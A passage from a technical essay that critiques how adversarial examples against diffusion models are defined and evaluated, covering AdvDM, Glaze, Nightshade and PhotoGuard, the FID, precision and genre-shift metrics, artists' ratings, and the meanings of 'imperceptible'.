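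AdvDM also has a smaller mismatch with the exact bound, which gives each noise level its own weight, whereas AdvDM weights all levels equally. Yu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* that equal weighting also weakens the attack. Their own attack shifts the average of the predicted noise, and they tested it on a model that fills in missing parts of a picture. They found that some noise levels were much more vulnerable than others, and that attacking only the most vulnerable level worked best when the attack could run for only a few iterations. An attacker who wants bad pictures would therefore choose noise levels differently from one who wants a low probability.

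### An adversarial example for every image

Even if its derivation were perfect, Definition 3.1 would imply that every image has an adversarial example, whatever the model and however small the budget. This is because some perturbation within the budget must give the lowest probability. With a budget of zero, the only permitted perturbation is no change, so every clean image would be an adversarial example of itself.

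With a classifier, one can check whether the label has changed, but Definition 3.1 provides no comparable test. It requires the probability to be as low as the budget allows but sets no threshold. An image can therefore satisfy the definition even if its probability is almost the same as the clean image's and every tool imitates the picture perfectly.

Read literally, the definition is also too narrow, because only the image with the lowest probability within the budget counts as adversarial. AdvDM takes 40 approximate steps towards that minimum. An image with the second-lowest probability would not qualify, even if it ruined every imitation.

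Requiring $\log p_\theta(x')$ to fall below a threshold, such as the value that 99% of real images exceed, would solve both problems. Some images would then have no adversarial example within a given budget, so a model could be robust. But $p_\theta$ can't be computed for a diffusion model, so nobody could apply the test exactly. And a threshold helps only if the model cannot use sufficiently improbable images.

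### Whether low probability means that the model cannot use the image

Flow-based models are a good place to look, because their probabilities can be computed. A flow model is an invertible function $f$ that turns a latent $z$ into an image of the same size. Inverting it gives the latent of any image, and the log-probability follows from

$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right| .$$

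The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, searched for perturbations that make the image's probability as low as possible within a budget. This is in effect Definition 3.1 with the exact probability, and it came more than three years earlier. They report the negative log-probability in bits per colour value, so a higher number means a less probable image. The table shows the averages for GLOW, a well-known flow model, on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and on photographs of bedrooms.

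| Budget, in colour steps | CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

Random guessing among the 256 possible values would give 8 bits per value. So at a budget of 4, the model gives a perturbed bedroom image a far lower probability than random guessing would. Random noise has a much smaller effect. On RealNVP, another flow model, the attack with a budget of 8 raised the bits per value for faces from 2.9 to 24.9, while uniform noise raised it to 5.8.

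These perturbed images are extreme successes under Definition 3.1, and they still look normal to a person. But the latent can record all of an image's features even when the model gives the image a very low probability. Because $f$ is invertible, the latent of the perturbed bedroom contains the whole picture, and running $f$ on it returns the bedroom. Someone copying or editing the image through its latent would still have everything in it.

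Pope and colleagues analyse a simple case that suggests how this can happen. If the data follow a normal distribution and the clean image lies at its centre, the most damaging perturbation points in the direction in which the data vary least. Suppose that real images vary in that direction with a standard deviation of one colour step. A perturbation of length 8 in the $L_2$ norm, which they use for this analysis, then moves the image eight standard deviations from the centre and lowers the probability density by a factor of about $8 \times 10^{13}$. The direction might be a faint pattern that cameras never produce and that is unrelated to what the picture shows.

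Perturbations can also make an image more probable. Pope and colleagues started from pure random noise, and with a budget of 8 they made it about as probable as real pictures. They also cite a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that, even without an attack, GLOW gives lower probabilities on several common datasets to the kind of images it was trained on than to images of other kinds. Low probability is therefore a poor definition of "the model does not recognise the image as real".

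The results above are for flow models, but Xue and colleagues found a result for diffusion models that is at least as awkward for the definition. They ran AdvDM in reverse, looking for the perturbation that *lowers* the denoiser's error. Lowering this error raises the guaranteed minimum probability the model gives the image, so these images should be the opposite of adversarial examples. They still spoiled image-to-image editing by blurring the results. The figures below are for the weakest of three editing strengths and a budget of 16/255. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images using neural network features.

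| Image given to the editor | FID of the edits | LPIPS of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62 | 0.09 |
| AdvDM (higher loss) | 252 | 0.51 |
| AdvDM reversed (lower loss) | 199 | 0.60 |

The reversed attack does less damage when measured by FID and more when measured by LPIPS. In a survey of 53 people who ranked the strength of several protections, a faster version of the reversed attack scored 4.34 out of 5 and AdvDM scored 2.03.

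Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss pulls an image towards an average of the training data, which is blurry. They derive this for an idealised model that has memorised its training images, so it is only a possible explanation. There may be another explanation for DreamBooth and similar tools. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) writes the gradient that changes the model's weights as $2J^{\top} r$, where $r$ is the denoiser's error on the image and $J$ describes how the denoiser's prediction changes with each weight. If the error were zero, the gradient would be zero too, and the model would learn nothing from the picture.

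The definition works better for textual inversion, the use that Liang and colleagues cared about most. Xue and colleagues rate AdvDM among the strongest attacks on textual inversion and the reversed attack among the weakest. This makes sense because textual inversion looks for the pseudo-word that minimises the same error that AdvDM has maximised, and it cannot change the model's weights to compensate. However, this explanation depends on the error, and an image with a high error need not have a low probability.

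### The encoder or the denoiser

In a latent diffusion model, $p_\theta$ is a distribution over latents, so the attack works on $p_\theta(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder. It can succeed because the encoder turns a small change in the image into a large change in the latent, or because the denoiser fails on a latent that has hardly changed. The derivation of AdvDM covers only the denoiser, but Xue and colleagues concluded that the attack succeeds through the encoder.

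They found that, for AdvDM and two other protections, the largest change in the latent was up to ten times the largest change in the image, with both measured on normalised scales. When they encoded perturbed images and decoded them without any denoising, the results already had the colour patches or blurring that later appeared in the edits. Attacking the latents directly hardly misled the denoiser, even when the changes were about ten times larger than those in the image.

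*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports a similar test with DreamBooth, in which fine-tuning on directly attacked latents did much less harm than fine-tuning on attacked images.

Some diffusion models have no encoder and remove noise directly from the pixels. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the same kind of attack on models with and without an encoder and compared edits of clean and perturbed images. The table gives the FID of the edits.

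| Model | Works on | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The comparison between DiT and Guided Diffusion is the most useful because both models were trained on ImageNet. They differ in architecture as well as in the encoder, but the difference in their results is large and the other models fit the same pattern. Xue and Chen point out that a denoiser is trained on images with all amounts of random noise, which probably makes it hard to mislead by adding a little more. The pixel rows also show the effect of the missing threshold. An attack that raises the loss as far as it can is an attempt to satisfy Definition 3.1, whether or not the model's edits get worse.

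Liang and colleagues' own results also pointed to the encoder. In an appendix, they tried an attack that only pushes the latent away from that of the clean image, without running the denoiser. After textual inversion, the generated pictures had an FID of 175 and a precision of 0.023, compared with 186 and 0.037 for AdvDM. They preferred AdvDM because, by eye, the encoder attack mostly added noise to the background and left the object recognisable.

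It helps to distinguish the part of the model that fails from the loss that guides the search. *DIA* (2025) sorts most later protections by whether they use an encoder loss or the diffusion loss, but a search with the diffusion loss also passes through the encoder. Liang and Wu compared the two losses on Van Gogh paintings with a budget of 17/255. The table gives the precision of the generated images, so lower values mean stronger protection.

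| Loss | Textual inversion | After cropping and resizing | DreamBooth | After cropping and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The diffusion loss protects better against textual inversion, especially if the imitator crops and resizes the pictures first. The encoder loss protects better against DreamBooth, where cropping completely removes the diffusion loss's protection. Liang and Wu point out that DreamBooth normally leaves the encoder unchanged. So even if most of the damage comes through the encoder, the denoiser's error can help identify which changes to the latent will hurt. Xue and colleagues' version of AdvDM skips the gradient through the denoiser, uses the denoiser's error as the direction in which to push the latent, and protects about as well as the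 original in half the time.

*VOID* (2026) estimates separately how much the encoder's mean and variance outputs can magnify a change in the image. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, the factor is 0.67 for the mean and 5.59 for the variance, and two later versions show the same contrast. A factor below 1 means that the mean shrinks perturbations, which seems to contradict the tenfold increase that Xue and colleagues measured. The two results may be compatible, because an image in that model has 48 times as many numbers as its latent. If the factor refers to overall $L_2$ distance, a change can shrink in total while the typical change per number grows up to 4.7 times. *VOID* attacks the variance, which makes the latent more random.

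Newer editors may need a different definition. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes one protection for editors built on transformers that weakens the attention through which the source image influences the result, and another that tries to control the whole path from noise to picture. Neither fits neatly under "encoder" or "denoiser", so a definition tied to one component would miss them.

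### The claim to be first, and a defence of the definition

Liang and colleagues describe themselves as the first to investigate adversarial examples for diffusion models systematically, which seems fair. Their claim that research on other generative models had produced no proper framework is harder to accept, because the 2017 definition by Kos and colleagues, unlike Definition 3.1, was explicit about what has to go wrong. The 2017 definition does not cover textual inversion, but it does cover part of what happens in latent diffusion. If the edits go wrong in the same way as a plain reconstruction of the perturbed image, an oracle could find the fault in the reconstruction.

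Pope and colleagues had already used probability as the criterion in 2019. Their theory assumes normally distributed data, as Liang and colleagues object, but the attacks Pope and colleagues ran on GLOW and RealNVP do not. Liang and colleagues added a way to try to apply the criterion when the probability can't be computed, and a use for it in protecting artists.

The best defence of Definition 3.1 is that it describes how to search for a useful perturbation. Liang and colleagues then test for failure separately, by measuring the quality of the pictures that a tool generates from perturbed images. On this reading, the gaps in the derivation matter little. Engineers often optimise a convenient quantity and then measure the one they care about, and the convenient quantity was a good choice for textual inversion.

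The paper claims a closer connection than that, however. Its argument starts from Bayes' rule,

$$p_\theta(x|c) = p_\theta(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(c|x)}{p_\theta(c)},$$

and assumes that the fraction is at least 1, because a condition extracted from an image should fit that image better than average. It follows that $p_\theta(x|c) \ge p_\theta(x)$. But this makes $p_\theta(x)$ a lower bound, and pushing down a lower bound does not push down the quantity above it. A perturbed painting could be very improbable in general and still quite probable given a pseudo-word learned from it, in which case the imitation would work.

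If the separate test decides whether a perturbation has worked, that test defines failure, and low probability should not be part of the definition of an adversarial example. The reversed attack could then count as a success, while a perturbed image that every tool still imitates well would not. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* defines success this way for fine-tuning, where protection succeeds when the adapted model reproduces the subject poorly.

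## What it means for a model to fail to extract features

To judge a perturbation by the pictures a tool makes from the perturbed image, we first have to say what the tool takes from that image. Liang and colleagues describe this as a random draw. Given an image $x$, the tool draws a condition $c$ from a distribution $p(c|x)$, which is the extraction, and then draws a new picture $x_g$ from $p(x_g|c)$. Taken together, the pictures follow

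$$p(x_g|x) = \int p(x_g|c)\,p(c|x)\,dc .$$

Extraction is random because the tools use random numbers. In image-to-image generation, the condition is a latent with fresh noise added, so no two runs start from the same $c$. In textual inversion, Liang and colleagues started each pseudo-word from a random vector and used a random sample picture and random noise at every training step. Two runs on the same five photographs will end with different pseudo-words, though both may reproduce the same aeroplane.

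A change in $c$ is therefore not a failure in itself. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, likewise warn that a perturbation can change a model's internal representation of an image without preventing the misuse the owner fears. Comparing the generated pictures is safer. In textual inversion and image-to-image generation, the second stage works the same way whichever image the user started from, so if pictures made from $x'$ differ systematically from pictures made from $x$, the difference must come through $c$. With DreamBooth, the two stages can't be separated, but we can still compare the final pictures.

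Liang and colleagues write the extraction as $p_\theta(c|x)$, where $\theta$ is the generator's weights. This notation omits the tool's settings, such as the number of training steps. They trained their pseudo-words for 5,000 steps in most experiments and 8,000 on Stable Diffusion, but an imitator may choose a different number. The notation also omits the other pictures the imitator puts in the same group, which affect the extraction too.

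### Four explanations for a bad picture

Suppose an imitator adapts a generator to an artist's perturbed paintings and gets disappointing results. One explanation is that the condition contains nothing usable, in which case the generator would produce much the same pictures whichever artist's work the imitator had collected. One test is to mix pictures generated from several artists' perturbed paintings and ask people to match each picture to its source. If they do no better than guessing, the condition contains nothing usable.

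The condition may instead be wrong, so that the generated pictures consistently show something else. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes Nightshade, a program that tries to cause this. It perturbs pictures of dogs so that people still see dogs, but a model trained on the pictures associates the word "dog" with the features of cats. An empty condition and a wrong one are both useless to the imitator, but they are different failures, because a model that draws good cats when asked for dogs has clearly extracted some features.

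A third possibility is that the condition has lost a single feature. The pictures show harbours, but not this artist's way of painting them. Whether that is a failure depends on what the imitator wanted. It is a failure for someone who wants to sell fake works by the artist, but not for someone who only needs pictures of harbours.

Finally, the pictures may be poor for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. The generator may be weak, the training too short or the random starting noise unlucky, in which case clean paintings would have given equally bad results. Ugliness that the perturbation causes is a different matter. If a perturbation puts a blotchy texture on every imitation, the artist benefits, even though the imitations still show the harbour and the brushwork.

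Liang and colleagues describe their goal as a condition outside the model's learned range, which is closest to an empty condition. In their pictures, however, the same search for perturbations leads to different kinds of failure in different tools. With textual inversion, the aeroplanes grow vaguer as the perturbation budget rises. With DreamBooth, imitations of Van Gogh acquire chaotic textures. When Stable Diffusion fills in a masked part of a perturbed picture, the new part loses some of its basic structure.

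### Glaze and the loss of style

Glaze, a free program for artists, tries to change only one feature of a picture, its style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023, *Glaze*) designed it to protect artists from imitators who train a generator further on their work. Earlier programs for hiding faces from recognition systems change all the features of a picture. Shan and colleagues argue that this wastes the budget, because an artist does not mind if a generator learns to draw the same subjects, such as harbours. But nobody can identify the numbers in a latent that hold the style, and they probably differ between, say, cubism, where shape matters more, and impressionism, where colour does.

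Glaze gets round this by making a second version of the painting. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a target style $T$. Glaze compares the average features of the artist's work with those of 1,119 candidate styles, keeps the candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance, and picks one at random.
2. Repaint the picture in that style. A style-transfer model, $\Omega$, turns the harbour watercolour into, for example, the same harbour as an oil painting by Van Gogh.
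3. Search for a perturbation that gives the original painting the features of the repainted one.

The search minimises

$$\big\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, usually the generator's own encoder, $p$ is the budget, measured as an LPIPS distance, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Both versions show the same harbour, so most of the difference between their features should concern style, and the search has little reason to change anything else. The separation is only approximate, because a style-transfer model also redraws details. The limit is also softer than the one in AdvDM. Glaze can exceed $p$ slightly if that brings the features close enough to the target.

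Shan and colleagues report a sign that protected images keep their content. Their imitator needs a caption for every painting, so they ran a captioning model on the protected images and added the artist's name to each result, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". The model still described the images correctly, though they support this with examples rather than a count. This makes it likely that the generator also learns the content, but not certain, because the captioning model is a different network.

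They also adapted Fawkes, a program for hiding faces, to the same extractor and LPIPS limit. The adapted version targets a random artwork by another artist, so the search has to change content as well as style. Artists rated it successful in 41.0% of cases, less than half the rate for Glaze. The comparison supports the idea that a perturbation aimed at one feature can protect better than one of the same size aimed at all features, at least when the imitator wants that feature.

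### What FID and precision measure

Liang and colleagues used two computed measures to decide whether extraction had failed. For FID, a program runs the real and the generated pictures through Inception, a network trained to classify images, and records a list of features for each picture. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features, and compares the summaries:

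$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. FID never compares one picture with another, only the two sets.

To calculate precision, the program draws a sphere in feature space around each real picture, reaching to one of its nearest real neighbours, for example the third nearest. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is calculated with the roles swapped, as the share of real pictures that fall inside spheres drawn around generated ones.

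In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and aeroplanes and divided them into groups of five. They learned a pseudo-word from each group and generated 50 pictures with it, which gave 10,000 pictures per category. For aeroplanes, perturbing the photographs with a budget of 8/255 raised FID from 39.22 to 169.67. They also varied the budget:

| Budget | FID | Precision | Recall |
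|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean images) | 54.03 | 0.659 | 0.242 |
| 2/255 | 54.49 | 0.295 | 0.276 |
| 4/255 | 116.79 | 0.090 | 0.342 |
| 8/255 | 186.05 | 0.037 | 0.464 |
| 16/255 | 217.09 | 0.015 | 0.569 |
| 32/255 | 240.30 | 0.001 | 0.801 |

At 2/255, FID and precision lead to different conclusions about whether the extraction failed, but both can be accurate for the same pictures. If many generated aeroplanes move a short way out of the spheres in different directions, precision falls, while the mean and covariance of the whole set, which FID uses, may hardly change.

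Another experiment by Liang and colleagues helps to decide which measure to believe. They computed perturbations of 8/255 against an ordinary image classifier and tested them on textual inversion. FID was 56.89 and precision 0.306, nearly the same as for AdvDM at 2/255, and they concluded that the attack had little effect. If they are right, we should conclude the same about AdvDM at 2/255. Alternatively, both perturbations worked, and a perturbation computed for a different kind of model already does considerable harm. The figures fit both interpretations, so somebody would have to look at the aeroplanes to choose between them.

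The clean values also vary. In the comparison with the classifier attack, Liang and colleagues report an FID of 55.19 and a precision of 0.547 for clean images, although the set-up is apparently the same as in the table above and the values for AdvDM at 8/255 are identical. The FID at 2/255 lies between the two clean values, so it shows no effect. The fall in precision from 0.547 or 0.659 to 0.295 is larger than the difference between the clean values, so it is probably real.

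Recall rises at every step, which would normally suggest improvement, but Liang and colleagues set it aside because it measures the diversity of the generated pictures rather than their likeness to the photographs. It may rise because widely scattered pictures have distant neighbours, which makes the spheres used to compute recall large enough to include many real photographs by accident.

Both FID and precision depend on what the generated pictures are compared with. The paper's general procedure compares them with the perturbed images from which the tool extracted $c$, while its detailed procedure for the experiments compares them with the whole dataset for the category. The dataset is the better choice, because a tool that reproduced a perturbed picture together with its perturbation should not get a perfect score. But using the dataset makes the test less strict in another way, because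 a pseudo-word that produces ordinary aeroplanes will score well even if they look nothing like the five that the user supplied. The test can therefore show that the model no longer learns "aeroplane", but not that it has lost the features of a particular aeroplane, which are what an artist cares about.

FID also needs many pictures, and it tends to be higher for smaller sets, so only values from sets of the same size should be compared. The clean value for aeroplanes was 39.22 in the main experiment, with 10,000 generated pictures, and 54.03 in the budget test, which apparently used 1,000. Kang and colleagues left FID out because it would not have been meaningful with their 100 test images.

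Low precision can also have different causes. The attack that only pushes the latent away from its original position left the objects largely recognisable, yet its precision (0.023) was slightly lower than AdvDM's at the same budget (0.037). Ranking the two attacks by precision would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by whether they hid the aeroplane.

### Genre shift and artists' ratings

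Evaluating Glaze requires measuring whether a generator has learned a style, which FID is not designed to do. Shan and colleagues developed a measure called CLIP-based genre shift. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to rank 40 genre labels (27 historical and 13 from digital art) for a picture made by the imitator. The picture counts as shifted if the artist's own genre is not among the top three.

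On real artworks, CLIP ranked the correct genre among its top three for 96.4% of pictures from WikiArt, a collection of mostly historical paintings, and 94.2% of pictures from ArtStation, a site for digital art. It recognises genres well, but a genre is much broader than one person's style. If an imitation of one impressionist looks like the work of another, the artist's style is lost without a shift in genre. Picking three of the 40 genres at random would also miss the correct one 92.5% of the time, so a genre shift of about 96% could mean that the pictures have a different style or no recognisable style. Glaze aims at a particular target style, but genre shift does not test whether the pictures have it.

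Shan and colleagues rely mainly on artists' ratings and use genre shift as a supplement. Each participant saw four original works and four imitations, then rated on a five-level scale how well the protection had succeeded. The artist-rated success rate is the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". At least ten people rated each case.

The researchers imitated four current artists, who provided works that had never been in a public training set, and 195 historical artists. Participants rated imitations of all four current artists and nine of the historical ones. For each artist, the researchers trained a generator on 80% of the works and then generated pictures from the captions of the rest. They used Stable Diffusion and DALL·E-mega, an open model with a different design. The budget for Glaze was an LPIPS of 0.05.

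| Generator and artists | Rated success, clean art | Rated success, Glaze | Genre shift, clean art | Genre shift, Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, current | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega, current | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

Raising the LPIPS budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the rated success on Stable Diffusion only from 93.3% to 96.1% for all artists together.

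Imitators can generate many pictures and keep the best, so Shan and colleagues also made 100 pictures per prompt from different random noise. In 4.3% of cases, at least one of the 100 belonged to the artist's genre. If about 4% of pictures keep the genre, as in the table, and each picture is an independent chance, that figure should be about 98%. Either the pictures that keep the genre are concentrated in a few artists and prompts, or the two tests used different criteria. If the pictures are concentrated, a small number of artists get almost no protection despite the 96% average.

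The ratings don't separate loss of style from other faults in the picture, since artists regard the protection as successful even when the imitation is just badly made. Genre shift can miss those faults, because CLIP can recognise the genre of an ugly picture. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, call computed measures unreliable for style mimicry and used only human judgement. They showed people pairs of pictures, one made from protected art and the other from unprotected art by the same artist. In one study they asked which picture looked better, and in another they asked which captured the artist's style better, regardless of defects.

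The two questions gave very similar results. Perhaps the perturbations damage quality and style together, or perhaps people cannot judge style separately when one of the pictures looks worse. The choice of participants also matters. Hönig and colleagues recruited online workers, while Shan and colleagues asked artists, who may notice a wrong brushstroke that a buyer would overlook. Hönig and colleagues argue that the buyer's opinion counts, since an imitation that satisfies buyers can take away the artist's income. Failure can reasonably be defined either as the imitator not learning the artist's style or as the imitator not being able to sell the results.

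### Pictures that fail without a perturbation

With DALL·E-mega, even without protection, artists rated the protection of current artists as successful in 31.9% of cases. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the model's poorer pictures, and the genre shift of 6.4% supports their explanation. Most of the pictures had the right genre but were not good enough to pass as imitations. These failures have unrelated causes and are not evidence that the perturbation works.

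Raters judged Glaze's protection successful slightly more often on DALL·E-mega (97.4%) than on Stable Diffusion (94.3%). Subtracting the values for clean art reverses the order, giving 65.5 percentage points for DALL·E-mega and 89.7 for Stable Diffusion. Subtraction is not entirely fair, because DALL·E-mega, the weaker generator, left less room for improvement. Of the ratings that did not already count as successes with clean art, Glaze changed about 96% on DALL·E-mega and 94% on Stable Diffusion. It is best to report both the clean and protected values, as Shan and colleagues do, so that readers can make whichever comparison they need.

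The failure condition has to include a comparison with the clean image. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a picture made from $x$ counts as a failure. A high $F(x')$ for the perturbed image $x'$ means that imitation will probably fail, but we need the difference $F(x') - F(x)$ to tell whether the perturbation is the reason. This comparison replaces the correct label used for classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues began with pictures that the network labelled correctly, so they knew that any mistake on the perturbed picture was new.

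The comparison works only if the model does well on clean images. Kang and colleagues studied generators that the provider has trained to produce ruined edits of protected images. They measured success by the LPIPS distance between an edit of the protected image and an edit of the clean one, made with the same prompt and random noise. An ordinary model scored 0.225, and most of the trained ones scored between 0.72 and 0.76. One version trained without part of the loss still reached 0.612, although it could no longer reconstruct clean images at all. Two ruined images can be far apart, so a large distance is not enough unless the output from the clean image is also good.

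Finding out whether the *particular* perturbation matters requires a second comparison, with random noise. Suppose that textual inversion fails on a perturbed photograph but would also fail on the same photograph with any noise of that size. The owner is protected either way, but textual inversion is then just sensitive to noise, and the search through the model's gradients has added nothing. If $r$ is random noise of the same size as $\delta$, then $F(x') - F(x+r)$ measures what the search contributed.

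Random noise with the same largest change as a perturbation can still have a smaller typical change. A perturbation made by many signed gradient steps with a budget of 8/255 usually changes many pixel values by 8 levels or close to it. Noise drawn uniformly from −8 to 8 has the same largest change, but its typical change (the root mean square) is only about 4.6 levels. A fairer comparison moves every value up or down by 8 levels at random, which makes the typical change at least as large as that of any perturbation within the budget. For Glaze, the noise should instead have an LPIPS of 0.05, because Glaze measures size with LPIPS.

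The table of Glaze results compares protected art with clean art but not with art that has random noise added. AdvDM's comparison with the classifier attack is closer to a control, since both perturbations have a budget of 8/255. The classifier attack lowered precision from 0.547 to 0.306, and AdvDM lowered it to 0.037. So a perturbation aimed at another model produces about half of the total fall, and the rest depends on computing the perturbation for the diffusion model. However, the classifier perturbation is not random noise, which might lower precision less.

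### Failure at one use and success at another

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that protection can appear to help the person editing the image. They edited clean and protected images with Stable Diffusion and measured how well each result matched the prompt, using CLIP-S and PAC-S++, two scores that compare images with text. They tested Glaze, Mist (the follow-up to AdvDM) and PhotoGuard, which pushes the latent or the edited output towards a chosen target. The table gives the share of images for which the edited protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the edited clean version.

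| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | photograph, prompt close to its caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard | photograph, prompt far from its caption | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard | photograph into a famous style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist | painting into an unrelated style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze | painting into an unrelated style | 54% | 57% |

If the perturbations had no effect, we would expect about 50%, or slightly more because ties count. The results for Mist and Glaze are only a little above that, but those for PhotoGuard are hard to explain as chance. Tang and colleagues suggest that the editor treats the perturbation as noise. The latents of a protected image stay noisier throughout the process, so the denoiser has more to replace with what the prompt describes.

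Tang and colleagues conclude that such protection does not disrupt editing, but this holds only for some purposes. They say that a misuse succeeds if the edit follows the prompt and keeps some content from the original image, yet their scores measure only how well it follows the prompt. An editor that ignored the original image entirely would probably score very well. If the photograph shows a girl going into a cabin and the prompt asks for two cats on a couch, the photograph can only make the prompt harder to follow, so the less the editor extracts from it, the better the edit will score. This may be why the share is higher for prompts that are far from the caption than for those close to it.

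A higher score can thus be a sign that the extraction has failed. That failure is harmless or even useful to someone who wants any Cubist picture, but if a real person's face disappears, it is a serious obstacle to someone trying to put that person into a false scene, however well the rest of the image follows the prompt. Checking whether the extraction has failed would also require measuring the likeness to the original image. Tang and colleagues show examples in which the likeness survives, but the percentages do not measure it.

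As a control, they also replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise with a standard deviation of 5, presumably in colour steps. In every combination they tried, edits of the noisy images again followed the prompts more closely, on average, than edits of clean images did. The effect on prompts therefore does not require a carefully computed perturbation like PhotoGuard's.

To see what a network still extracts from a protected image, Martin and colleagues took nine pictures in different styles and made four versions of each: clean, protected by Glaze, protected by Nightshade, and protected by both. They fed all 36 images into a network that detects protective perturbations and plotted its internal features so that images with similar features lie close together. The four versions of each picture clustered together, and the protections produced only smaller groupings within each cluster.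 If Glaze removed everything a network can extract, the versions would not cluster by content. The result fits the idea that Glaze changes one feature and leaves the rest.

This is weak evidence about generators, though. The features come from a perturbation detector, not a generator. There are also only nine pictures, and this kind of map preserves which images are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between them. An image can remain recognisable in one network's features while another network learns the wrong style from it. The captioning model that correctly described Glaze's protected images is an example.

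A single score may not separate two different failures in the same tool. Kang and colleagues trained generators to respond to a protected image with a high-contrast pattern containing an identifier for that image. After further changes to one model's weights, its edits lost the pattern and broke down into unstructured texture. Both kinds of edit are far from the edit of the clean image, so both get a high LPIPS score. The difference hardly matters to an owner who only wants to prevent editing, but it matters to anyone who hoped to use the identifier to prove where the picture came from. In the terms used above, the pattern is a deliberately chosen wrong condition, and the texture is close to an empty condition.

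Kang and colleagues also found that one of their 100 test images never received any protection, although the average over all 100 was high. An adversarial example is a single image, so a high average does not show that every image in the set is one. Style mimicry poses the opposite difficulty, because the imitator trains on many works at once. When artists could protect only a quarter of those works, the rated success of Glaze fell to 87.2%. The same protected painting can thus contribute to a failure in one collection and presumably have almost no effect in another where every other work is clean. For tools of this kind, it makes more sense to call a set of images adversarial than a single image.

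Changing other parts of the process had less effect in Shan and colleagues' tests. Rated success stayed above 90% when the artist and the imitator used different feature extractors. On scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the researchers could not inspect, it was 92.5% for current artists, compared with 6.2% for clean art. These results show that Glaze does not depend on one set-up, but they cover only the set-ups that Shan and colleagues chose. Hönig and colleagues found that a model that fails on the published file may no longer fail if the imitator processes the file first.

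The failure condition therefore has to name the whole pipeline $A$, from the published file to the finished picture. This includes any processing, the other images in the collection, the tool and its settings, and the prompt. It also has to name the feature $\phi$ that the imitator wants, since a picture can keep the harbour and lose the brushwork. Writing $F_{A,\phi}(x)$ for the probability that $A$ fails to reproduce $\phi$ from $x$, the condition becomes

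$$F_{A,\phi}(x') - F_{A,\phi}(x) \ge \tau, \qquad F_{A,\phi}(x) \text{ small},$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest increase that counts. For a set of images, $x$ and $x'$ stand for the clean and the perturbed set. An image can satisfy this for textual inversion and style while failing it for image-to-image editing and content, and there is no contradiction in that. The value of $\tau$ depends on what a successful imitation costs the artist. Someone who would lose a commission to a single convincing forgery needs a much larger $\tau$ than someone who only wants to make imitation tedious.

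## What it means for two images to look the same

A perturbation that spoils a model's imitations of a painting helps the artist only if viewers still see the painting the artist wanted to show. Researchers usually call a perturbation within the budget "imperceptible", but the word has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Two images are *indistinguishable* if people who see them side by side find no difference. A perturbed image is *unsuspicious* if people who see it alone have no reason to think anyone altered it. It has the *same content* if people would say it shows the same thing as the clean image. It is *acceptable* if the owner would publish it in place of the clean image. An image can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

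| Change | Indistinguishable | Unsuspicious | Same content | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cream wall in a photograph turns pale green | no | yes | yes | not to a firm that sells the cream paint |
| A picture moves sideways by one pixel | yes | yes | yes | not if it is a tile that must line up with its neighbours |
| Faint ripples appear in the flat sky of a painting | no | perhaps | yes | depends on the artist |
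| A photographed lizard turns bright red | no | no | yes | probably not |
| A handwritten 3 becomes a neat 5 | no | yes | no | no |

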